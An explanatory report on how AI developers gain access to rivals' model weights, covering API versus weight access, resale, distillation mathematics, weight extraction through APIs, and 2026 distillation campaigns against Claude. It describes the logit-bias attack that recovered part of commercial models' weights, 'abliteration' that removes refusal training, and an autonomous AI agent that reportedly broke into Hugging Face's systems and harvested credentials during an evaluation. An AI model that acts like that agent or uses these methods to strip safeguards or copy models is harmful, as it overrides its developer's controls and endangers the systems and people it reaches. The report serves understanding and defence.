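# Access by One AI Developer to Another Developer's Proprietary Model Weights

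## What model weights are and how holding them differs from using an API

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquired in training, which determine what it outputs. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model without its developer's involvement. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), almost never give that file to a rival. The known exceptions are partnerships. Microsoft (2026) has announced a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, and Apple reportedly has some kind of access to Gemini. As far as the public record shows, most other dealings between developers run through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back while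 the model stays on machines that its developer or a reseller controls.

Most of the contracts are secret, so outsiders rely on company announcements, technical documentation, press reports and regulators' findings with the names removed. Because these sources use words such as "access" and "licence" loosely, the terms need defining first.

### From training to a file of numbers

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, calls the strength of each connection between units a weight. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by US Federal Trade Commission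 staff, puts the number of weights at billions or trillions per model.

Training sets the weights. Software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or parts of words, averaging about three quarters of an English word), compares the model's guess at the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which FTC staff equate to roughly 112 million novels. This first phase, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model, for instance on a large collection of medical images or on people's rankings of the model's answers. The same report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions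 of dollars, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models already in training cost close to $1 billion.

Inference means running a finished model. It requires the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers connect. The consultancy Scott Logic points out in *The Rise of Open Weights* that inference does not require the training data. It also costs many orders of magnitude less than training. A company that obtained the weights and the architecture would therefore skip the most expensive part of building the model.

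The file itself is small for something so costly. Its size is a single multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. It takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common and more precise format, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers now rarely disclose parameter counts for their best models, so the trillion is a round number used to illustrate scale.

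A terabyte of model weights is easy to copy but harder to use, because the chips that do the arithmetic need the weights in their own fast memory. At 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, holding the weights takes thirteen chips, and the conversations being handled need additional memory. A commercial service needs many such groups of chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that releasing a model's weights does little for someone who lacks the computing infrastructure to serve them.

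Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, while those whose weights the developer keeps secret are called proprietary or closed. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, which by the usual definition also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none met that requirement. It also reproduces a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four open. Once weights are published, nobody can recall the copies other people have made.

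A developer without access to a rival's weights can still learn from the rival's outputs. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and the teacher's answers can be enough to do this. For example, the developers of Vicuna, an early chatbot, started with the weights of Meta's LLaMA and trained them further on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, which did not require OpenAI's weights.

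### What stays on the provider's side

Suppose an engineer at one AI company wants a rival's model to check some code. The engineer's program sends the code, an instruction and an account key over the internet. The provider's software checks the key, and a filter may screen the text for forbidden uses. The software then converts the text into tokens and sends them to chips that already have the weights in memory. At each layer of the model, the chips combine the weights with the previous layer's output to produce intermediate values called activations. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Another filter may check the result before the software returns it to the engineer, and the provider may keep a log of the exchange.

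The engineer receives a block of text, while the weights, activations, filters and logs stay with the provider. The customer also uses a system rather than the bare model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. An API usually adds less to the model than a chat product does, but the provider still decides what to add and can change it quickly.

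Running the model also lets the provider watch how people use it. In 2026 Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned them. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, attributes the discovery partly to the company's oversight of the system on which Claude operates. Policy researchers call this general approach structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering capabilities through controlled interfaces so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

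In 2026 OpenAI came close to revoking a rival's access to its models. The rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, had agreed to buy the startup behind Cursor, a coding tool that offered OpenAI's models to its users. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would phase out Cursor's access, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The change of control at Cursor had given OpenAI a limited time to cancel, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Within hours Anthropic, which competes with both OpenAI and SpaceX, said it planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor. OpenAI never cut off access, and on 2 December it reached a new agreement with SpaceX that had stronger protections on the use of its models and their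 outputs, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

In its announcement, OpenAI refers to "providing OpenAI models to Cursor" and gives a shutoff date. A supplier that can set such a date is almost certainly still running the models itself or through a reseller, rather than having handed over the weights, though this is an inference from the wording. If SpaceX had held the weights, OpenAI's notice might have ended SpaceX's right to run them, but the files would have stayed on SpaceX's disks.

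### Forms of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale. These scales mostly describe what a developer offers to the public or to ordinary customers. Arrangements between two companies need a few more levels, because one company may store, resell or modify another's weights under a private contract. The table gives the usual position for each form, though individual contracts can differ.

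| Form of access | Who can read the weights | Who can change them | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| API with fine-tuning | The developer | The developer's systems, using the customer's data | The developer, for the customised version too |
| Model resold by a cloud company | The developer, and the reseller unless technical controls prevent it | The developer, by supplying a new version; the reseller only if the contract allows | The reseller, for its customers; the developer, by ending the resale contract |
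| Weights hosted on another company's hardware | The developer, and the host unless encryption or other controls prevent it | The developer | The developer, by removing its files; the host, by switching off the machines |
| Weights delivered in sealed form | The developer; the recipient can run them but not read them while the seal holds | The developer | The developer, if the sealed system needs its continuing permission to run |
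| Full copy with rights to modify | Both companies | Both companies | Nobody by technical means; the contract may end the right to use the copy |

To fine-tune a model through an API, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them. The customer pays for the altered weights and can use them, but never receives them. Solaiman notes that some APIs allow only queries and that developers may choose to add fine-tuning.

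Resale has become a major channel. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud's Model Garden* that OpenAI's exclusive distribution arrangement with Microsoft expired in April 2026. OpenAI has since taken its models to Amazon's cloud and agreed to sell them through the cloud of Google, its direct competitor, according to the report. It also states that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

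Resale also shifts some oversight to the reseller. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for reselling models, the developer cannot see customers' prompts or the logs. Automated checks may look for breaches of the developer's terms, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from AWS, Amazon's cloud arm. Some developers also require human review as a condition of supplying a model, and AWS's *Data retention* specifies that Amazon's own staff carry it out and do not share the content. The developer therefore has to trust the reseller, which may be building competing models, to police how customers use the developer's model.

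Sealed delivery depends on confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted even while the chips are processing it and can prove which software is running. The recipient owns the machine but cannot read the data inside it. How well the seal would hold against an owner determined to break it depends on the engineering, and the table's entry assumes that it would hold.

A single model can fit several rows. For example, a developer that sells API access from rented data centres also stores its weights on someone else's hardware, and the customer may not know who owns it.

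### Possession, readability and rights

Below, "weight access" means the ability to read, copy or run the weights oneself. These abilities do not always go together, as with the sealed machine. News reports tend to blur a broader set of questions: whether a company physically possesses a copy on disks it controls, whether its staff can read that copy as usable numbers rather than scrambled data, and what the law and the contract permit the company to do with the model.

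A thief who steals an unencrypted weights file possesses it and can read it, but has no legal right to use it. A data-centre operator storing an encrypted file for a customer may possess it without being able to read it or having a right to use it. An ordinary API customer has a legal right to use the model through the API, but does not possess the weights and cannot read them. OpenAI's *Business terms*, for example, grant customers a "non-exclusive right to access and use the Services", which includes building products on the API, but that right does not require OpenAI to hand over weights.

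Bedrock is a good test because Amazon documents it in some detail. In each region where the service operates, Amazon owns and runs one account per model developer, which the developer cannot enter. After the developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's "inference and training software" in that account, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The passage does not mention weights, but a model cannot run without them, so Amazon's machines must hold a working copy. That nearly settles whether Amazon possesses the weights, but not whether its staff can read them. The documentation on abuse detection refers to a "zero operator access" design, meant to keep Amazon's own operators out, but a security policy does not prove that nobody at the company could open the file. Reselling a model's answers implies permission to run the model, but not to study it, fine-tune it for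 Amazon's own products or train another model on its outputs.

The word "licence" causes the most confusion because it can mean a right to call an API, to run a copy of the model, or to modify the model and build on it. Microsoft's announcement establishes that it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, but not which files it holds or what its engineers may do with them.

FTC staff used non-public internal documents to examine three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that more than one of the three gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies, which the staff define as including the models themselves, training methods and source code. In certain cases the cloud company also had rights to test or commercialise them. This evidence is stronger than a press release because the companies had to produce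 the documents. But the staff removed identifying details to protect trade secrets, and their evidence from the companies ends in September 2024. Readers cannot tell which cloud company received which technology, or whether "access" in a given case meant a copy of the weights, a look at the code or a right that the company had not yet used.

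## What another developer's weights allow, and what they do not reveal

A company with a readable copy of another developer's weights can do several things that an API customer cannot. Most of the evidence about these uses comes from open-weight models and from companies working with their own models, because the few companies that hold a rival's secret weights publish little about what they do with them.

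### Running the model on one's own terms

An API customer pays the provider's price and accepts its rate limits, usage rules and filters. A company with the weights pays for chips, electricity and engineers instead, and can run the model as much as its hardware allows. Whether this is cheaper depends largely on how busy the company keeps the chips. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run production work on Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less to run than American alternatives, according to the news site SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. That figure compares different models, so it does not show what a company would save by running its own copy of a proprietary model.

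Independence from the provider can matter more than price. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its production systems. An autonomous AI agent had got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done.

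Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to do its analysis with frontier models behind commercial APIs. The providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. CBS News names Claude Opus and Claude Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company's systems. A few days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had arisen during one of its own model evaluations.

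A refusal can come from a filter that the provider runs alongside the model, or from the model's own training. A company that runs the weights itself avoids the filter but not the training. Hugging Face's statement does not specify which blocked its requests, and GLM-5.2 evidently did the job without modification. The model's licence also helped, since it sets no usage caps and requires no registration, as SAN points out. A company running a partner's proprietary model might have to follow stricter rules, but the partner could not block a request during an emergency.

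Holding the weights also lets a company keep running a model that the owner has withdrawn, for as long as its contract permits, or longer if it is willing to break the contract. When an API provider retires a model, customers whose products depend on it have to move to a newer one and test those products again.

Even with the same weights, a model's outputs may not repeat exactly. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B sort financial headlines into categories. When the model wrote out long reasoning first, its labels matched between sessions only about 88% of the time. The chips rounded numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they were handling together, and the differences built up over hundreds of tokens. With reasoning turned off, the short answers were the same every time.

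### Looking inside the model and changing it

An API returns few or none of a model's logits and activations, but someone running the weights can record all of them. This makes interpretability research possible, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its outputs. A researcher might record activations over thousands of texts, find a pattern that appears whenever the text is about a certain subject, and then alter that pattern during the calculation to see whether the answer changes. Safety auditors ask for white-box access partly to run such tests.

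The weights also allow their holder to compute gradients. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one per weight, giving how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower some measure of error, L. Software obtains it by running the model forwards and then working backwards through the layers. Training repeats one small step many times:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × ∂L/∂(weight)

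Someone can also take the derivative with respect to the input instead of the weights. This indicates which parts of a prompt most influence the answer and makes it much easier to search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

A company with the weights can also fine-tune the model on any data and by any method, without a provider's checks, and the work need not be expensive. LoRA, one of the techniques that Ghita and colleagues tested, leaves each original matrix of weights W untouched and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is a correction to it:

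W_effective = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin the two matrices are, and α scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank of 16 means training only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

A developer with access to another's weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further changes to the weights can undo that training. One family of methods, "abliteration", removes a model's general tendency to refuse requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", though the count probably includes many repackaged copies of the same models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A developer that gives its weights to a partner therefore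 relies on the partner to keep the safeguards in place, and would not see if they were lost.

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. To decide which layers to cut, Ghita and colleagues compared the activations going into each layer with those coming out:

block influence = 1 − average cosine similarity(input, output)

A score near zero means the layer barely changes the direction of what passes through it, so the researchers removed such layers first. They also removed individual units within layers, then repaired the damage by training the smaller model to imitate the original. They cut Qwen3-32B to 16% of its size, or roughly 5 billion parameters, and it was still useful on the headlines. Its scores on general-knowledge tests collapsed well before that point, although training on the original model's written reasoning recovered some of the loss. This pruning suits a company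 that wants a cheap specialized model more than one that wants a small general model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It generally works only if the models have the same architecture and derive from a common model, as two fine-tuned versions of one base model do. A developer could merge several variants it had made of a rival's model, but it could not usefully average the rival's model with an unrelated one.

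### Distillation with full access

A frontier developer may have little interest in running a rival's model as a product and more in using it to improve its own models. Developers can already distil a rival's model by training their own on the text its API returns, and some have done so on a large scale. With the weights, they would also have the model's activations and its probability for every possible next token. This is one reason the terms of Apple's reported access to Gemini matter.

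At each position in a text, the teacher computes a logit z for every token v in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ is usually 1 or more, and higher values flatten the distribution, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The student produces its own probabilities, p_S(v), for the same position. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

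KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

It is zero only when the two match exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over all positions, usually alongside the ordinary error in predicting the next token of the text. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write the standard combination as

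L = (1 − α) × L_text + α × τ² × KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

where α, which has nothing to do with the α in LoRA, sets how much the teacher counts.

A text-only API returns one token drawn from the teacher's distribution p_T, but not p_T itself. At that position, the student can do no better than treat the drawn token as having probability 1 and all others 0. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the divergence then reduces to −log p_S(drawn token), the error that ordinary fine-tuning minimises.

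Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the prompt is "Tomorrow's weather will be". The student initially gives each word a probability of 0.25, while the teacher gives some words clearly higher probabilities than others. At a temperature of 1, the training push on each of the student's logits equals the target probability minus the student's current probability. The last column assumes that the API returned "cloudy", which it would do 30% of the time.

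| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the full distribution | Push from the single word "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| cloudy | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| rainy | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The full distribution moves every logit in the right direction. Training on the single word pushes "sunny", the teacher's first choice, down just as hard as "purple". If the student saw thousands of answers to this one prompt, the errors would cancel and the average push would equal that in the fourth column. But real training text seldom contains the same long context twice, and vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12, giving the student more information about how the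 teacher ranks the unlikely words.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, proved how fast a student can close the gap in the worst case. Let S be the number of possible inputs, A the number of possible outputs and n the number of examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the student's remaining error shrinks in proportion to

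- √(S × A / n) with sampled outputs alone,
- S × A / n if the teacher also reveals the probability of each sampled output,
- S / n with the teacher's full distribution.

A student that sees only samples needs four times as many examples to halve its error, while one that sees the full distribution needs twice as many, regardless of vocabulary size. The theorem applies to a student that learns each input separately, like entries in a table. A language model carries over what it learns from one context to similar ones, so the advantage of seeing the full distribution should be much smaller in practice than in the formulas.

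Activations give the student something further to imitate. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, took the activations from the teacher's middle layer, h_T, and those from the student's, h_S. The student's layers are narrower, so a learned matrix R translates its activations to the teacher's width. After scaling both to length 1, training reduces the squared difference between them:

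L_activations = mean squared error( h_T / ‖h_T‖ , R h_S / ‖R h_S‖ )

This term is then added to the losses for text and logits.

Even with full access to a teacher model's weights, a developer can train a student to match its logits token by token only if the two models have compatible vocabularies. Rival developers usually split text into tokens in different ways, so the student's developer must either adopt the teacher's vocabulary or use a more complicated method to translate between the two.

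The volume of data is a second obstacle. At two bytes per logit, a vocabulary of 100,000 requires 200 kilobytes per token of training text, so five billion tokens would fill a petabyte. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) also estimates that billions of tokens require petabytes. A common solution, which Guigon and colleagues used, is to keep only the 128 highest logits at each position. The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead stores the teacher's last activations and recalculates the logits when training needs them, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That method requires the teacher's final layer as well as its outputs. DeepSeek does this because estimates from single tokens, which need fewer resources, can make training noisy and unstable, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

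### How much logits and activations add

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent difference between training on a teacher's written answers and matching its logits. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems. It averaged 15.6% on four sets of competition questions at the start and 17.3% after fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers. Matching the teacher's logits raised the average to 32.8%. But the two methods also used different training data. Fine-tuning used a fixed set of the teacher's answers, whereas in the logit method the teacher scored the student's own attempts, so the training corrected mistakes the student actually made.

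The same experiment included a text-only method that did better still, at 45.9%. The teacher compared several of its own answers with the student's attempts, wrote a list of marking criteria and graded the attempts against it. The student trained on those grades. This method probably did better partly because the teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In a fixed set of attempts, the teacher tended to assign higher probability to fluent wrong solutions than to correct ones in an unfamiliar style. A company with only API access can use the grading method, but it needs many calls to the teacher, which the provider could notice or limit.

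Closer comparisons find smaller effects. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes training a student to reproduce, without help, the improvement a model gets from having past experience in its prompt. Training on sampled tokens retained 84.2% of that improvement and matching the full distribution retained 82.0%, so the additional information gave no benefit. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), using the full distribution scored higher on two measures, 84.1 against 82.1 and 60.0 against 57.3. Even the lower-scoring method, however, used the teacher's probability for each sampled token, which a text-only API does not supply.

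For pre-training, Guigon and colleagues compared logit matching with training on ordinary text without a teacher. Logit matching gave slightly better results on every benchmark. In the larger of their two student models, it lowered the error rate on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 44.0% to 42.8%.

Adding activations made no consistent difference to those students' test scores, but two other experiments found gains. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), matching activations as well as logits improved HellaSwag results by 2% to 3% over logits alone. *DistillLens* (2026) reports a gain of 3.1 to 3.6 points on Rouge-L, which measures how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text. Guigon and colleagues suspect that many earlier studies exaggerated the benefit, because researchers tuned the new method more carefully than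 the logit-only baseline or gave the two different amounts of computing.

Copying the teacher's whole distribution can do some harm. He and colleagues tested it in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that uses less text, selected more carefully. Their student improved at reasoning but learned facts more slowly than it did from ordinary text. By then it had learned most of the facts the teacher predicted confidently. For the rest, the teacher spread its probability over many tokens and gave little guidance. The researchers fixed most of the problem by using the teacher only at positions where its distribution was concentrated, and the student's reasoning scores reached 1.6 to 1.7 times those from ordinary training. Finding those positions requires the teacher's full distribution.

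On this evidence, the main benefit of weights for distillation may be practical. The holder can generate as much text as its chips allow and choose among text, logits and activations for each task, both without the provider watching.

### What the file leaves out

The weights do not include the training data, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages it memorised. They also do not include the training code, the order of the data, the settings the developer tried and dropped, or the results of failed experiments. Experiments can cost far more than the final run. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final run of its V3 model, excluding "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

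The mid-training experiment used OLMo-2, a family of models whose makers published the training recipes and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) along with the final weights. The researchers could therefore restart from a checkpoint saved after 4 trillion tokens of training and change one thing at a time. With only the final weights, they could have fine-tuned the model but not rerun the middle of its training.

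*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with what RAND, an American research organisation, calls "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A stolen weights file gives "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research. An insight produces no model by itself, but a company with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's rankings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before it was published could have made each of their later models much more usable.

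Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model. That seems right for a company that already trains frontier models, since a rival's weights lose value as newer models appear. A company that cannot afford to train such a model would gain more from the weights.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. The RAND researchers identified 44 ways insights could leak, based on a workshop and interviews with experts. They also recommend protecting the weights before adding measures for insights, partly because someone who has the weights can learn some insights from them.

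Weights most readily reveal a model's architecture. A weights file is a collection of matrices, and their shapes show how many layers the model has and how wide each one is. For example, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 has 34 layers and a width of 2,560. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the matrix that converts tokens into numbers has about 256,000 rows and 2,560 columns, or some 655 million weights, a sixth of the model. The shapes would also show whether a model divides its work among specialised sub-networks, a design known as mixture of experts, and how many there are.

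Further inferences take more work. An engineer can subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version to see which layers changed and by how much. Running the model on many kinds of text gives clues about its training data, such as which languages it covers and roughly when it ends. These methods do not reveal the exact data mixture or the learning rate with any certainty, or why the developer chose one design over another. A rival's engineer who saw an unusual feature in the architecture would still have to run experiments to find out whether it helped.

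### What it takes to use the file

RAND's word "immediate" applies only if the recipient can get the model running. The shapes of the matrices do not fully specify the calculation. An engineer also needs to know, for example, how the model represents the position of each word and which mathematical function each layer applies. A mistake in these details may make the model's answers worse without causing a crash, and without the original system for comparison, the engineer could take a long time to notice.

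Most open-weight releases come with a configuration file, and public software exists to run them. A licensed partner would probably receive working code and could ask the owner's engineers for help, while a thief who took only the weights would have neither. The weights file also lacks much of the know-how for serving a model cheaply, such as ways to store weights in fewer bits and to route work in mixture-of-experts models. The RAND researchers count this know-how among the insights worth protecting.

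Hardware can be another obstacle. The weights will load on any chip with enough memory, but fast inference depends on code written for a particular kind of chip. A company that uses Nvidia's chips and received a model built for TPUs, Google's AI processors, would have to rewrite and retest parts of that code. If its chips did not support the weights' number format, it would also have to convert the weights, which could require more memory or reduce accuracy. Even when pruning an open-weight model, Ghita and colleagues chose only shapes that standard software handles efficiently, to avoid writing special code for each one.

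Frontier developers employ people who do this kind of work every day, so working with a rival's weights would be an engineering project with a predictable outcome for them. A smaller company might first have to hire such people or pay a cloud provider that already employs them.

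## How much of a model can be copied through its API

A developer that can only send text to a rival's model and read the answers may still try to copy it. "Model stealing" can mean working out the model's weights from its outputs, or training an imitation, a separate model with its own weights that behaves like the original. Researchers have recovered a small part of some commercial models' weights, and providers then blocked or restricted the method they used. Imitation is widespread, and in 2026 it became a dispute between the United States and China.

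### Recovering the actual weights

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, described the first attack to extract precise information about the weights of commercial language models through their APIs. It exploits the last step of the model's calculation. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

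logits = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is much larger than h. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, turned 8,192 hidden numbers into 32,000 logits, so the logits could not all vary independently. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Each set of three logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, but every point would lie on the same plane. Someone who saw enough points could work out that h was 2 without seeing anything inside the model.

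For real models, the researchers collected the logits for more than h random prompts and used singular value decomposition to count the independent directions in them. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size (h) of 2,048, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached about 2,048, then stopped rising.

The same decomposition also yields the last layer, W, in a scrambled form, W × G, where G is an unknown h by h matrix. The outputs alone cannot fully determine G, because a model with W × G as its last layer and its hidden vectors multiplied by the inverse of G would produce the same logits.

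No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned complete logits. But OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias, B, to the logits of chosen tokens to steer the model's wording. A large bias pushed an unlikely token i into the top five alongside a reference token R. The log-probabilities y of the two tokens share a normalising term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference between their original logits z:

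z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered all the logits, apart from a constant that does not affect the model's output. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
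| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. For ada and babbage, the extracted layer was almost identical to the real one after the researchers corrected for G. They did not extract the layer from the newer models, to keep those weights secure, and deleted the data they had collected. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at about 4,096.

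OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their APIs in response. One defence Carlini and colleagues proposed was to forbid customers from setting a bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias setting would block every version of the attack they tested, but they warned that other settings might leak the same information.

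The last layer is a small part of a large model. In a model with a trillion parameters, a hidden size of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would contain a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. A rival can roughly estimate the whole model's size from the hidden size, but the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer itself.

The method stops at the last layer because only that layer is a plain multiplication. Earlier layers apply nonlinear functions between their multiplications, so linear algebra cannot recover their weights from the outputs. Other researchers had already extracted entire networks, but these were small and used a simple function called ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The researchers changed the input by tiny amounts and measured how the output responded. A language model takes whole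 tokens as input, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts, and it has attention and other components that the older attacks cannot handle. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, and did not expect to steal an entire commercial model.

### The campaigns against American models

A company without access to a rival's model weights can still distil the model's abilities from its answers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* dates the alleged campaign to between 22 April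 and 5 June.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents, long tasks |

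Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the three developers in its February post allegedly used services that resell access through large pools of accounts. A single request, such as one for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, could look harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from accounts that seemed coordinated. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would produce examples for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

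Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account information and reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post describes this evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also had a policy interest, since it used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

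Other American developers made similar complaints that month. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Lawfare reported that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

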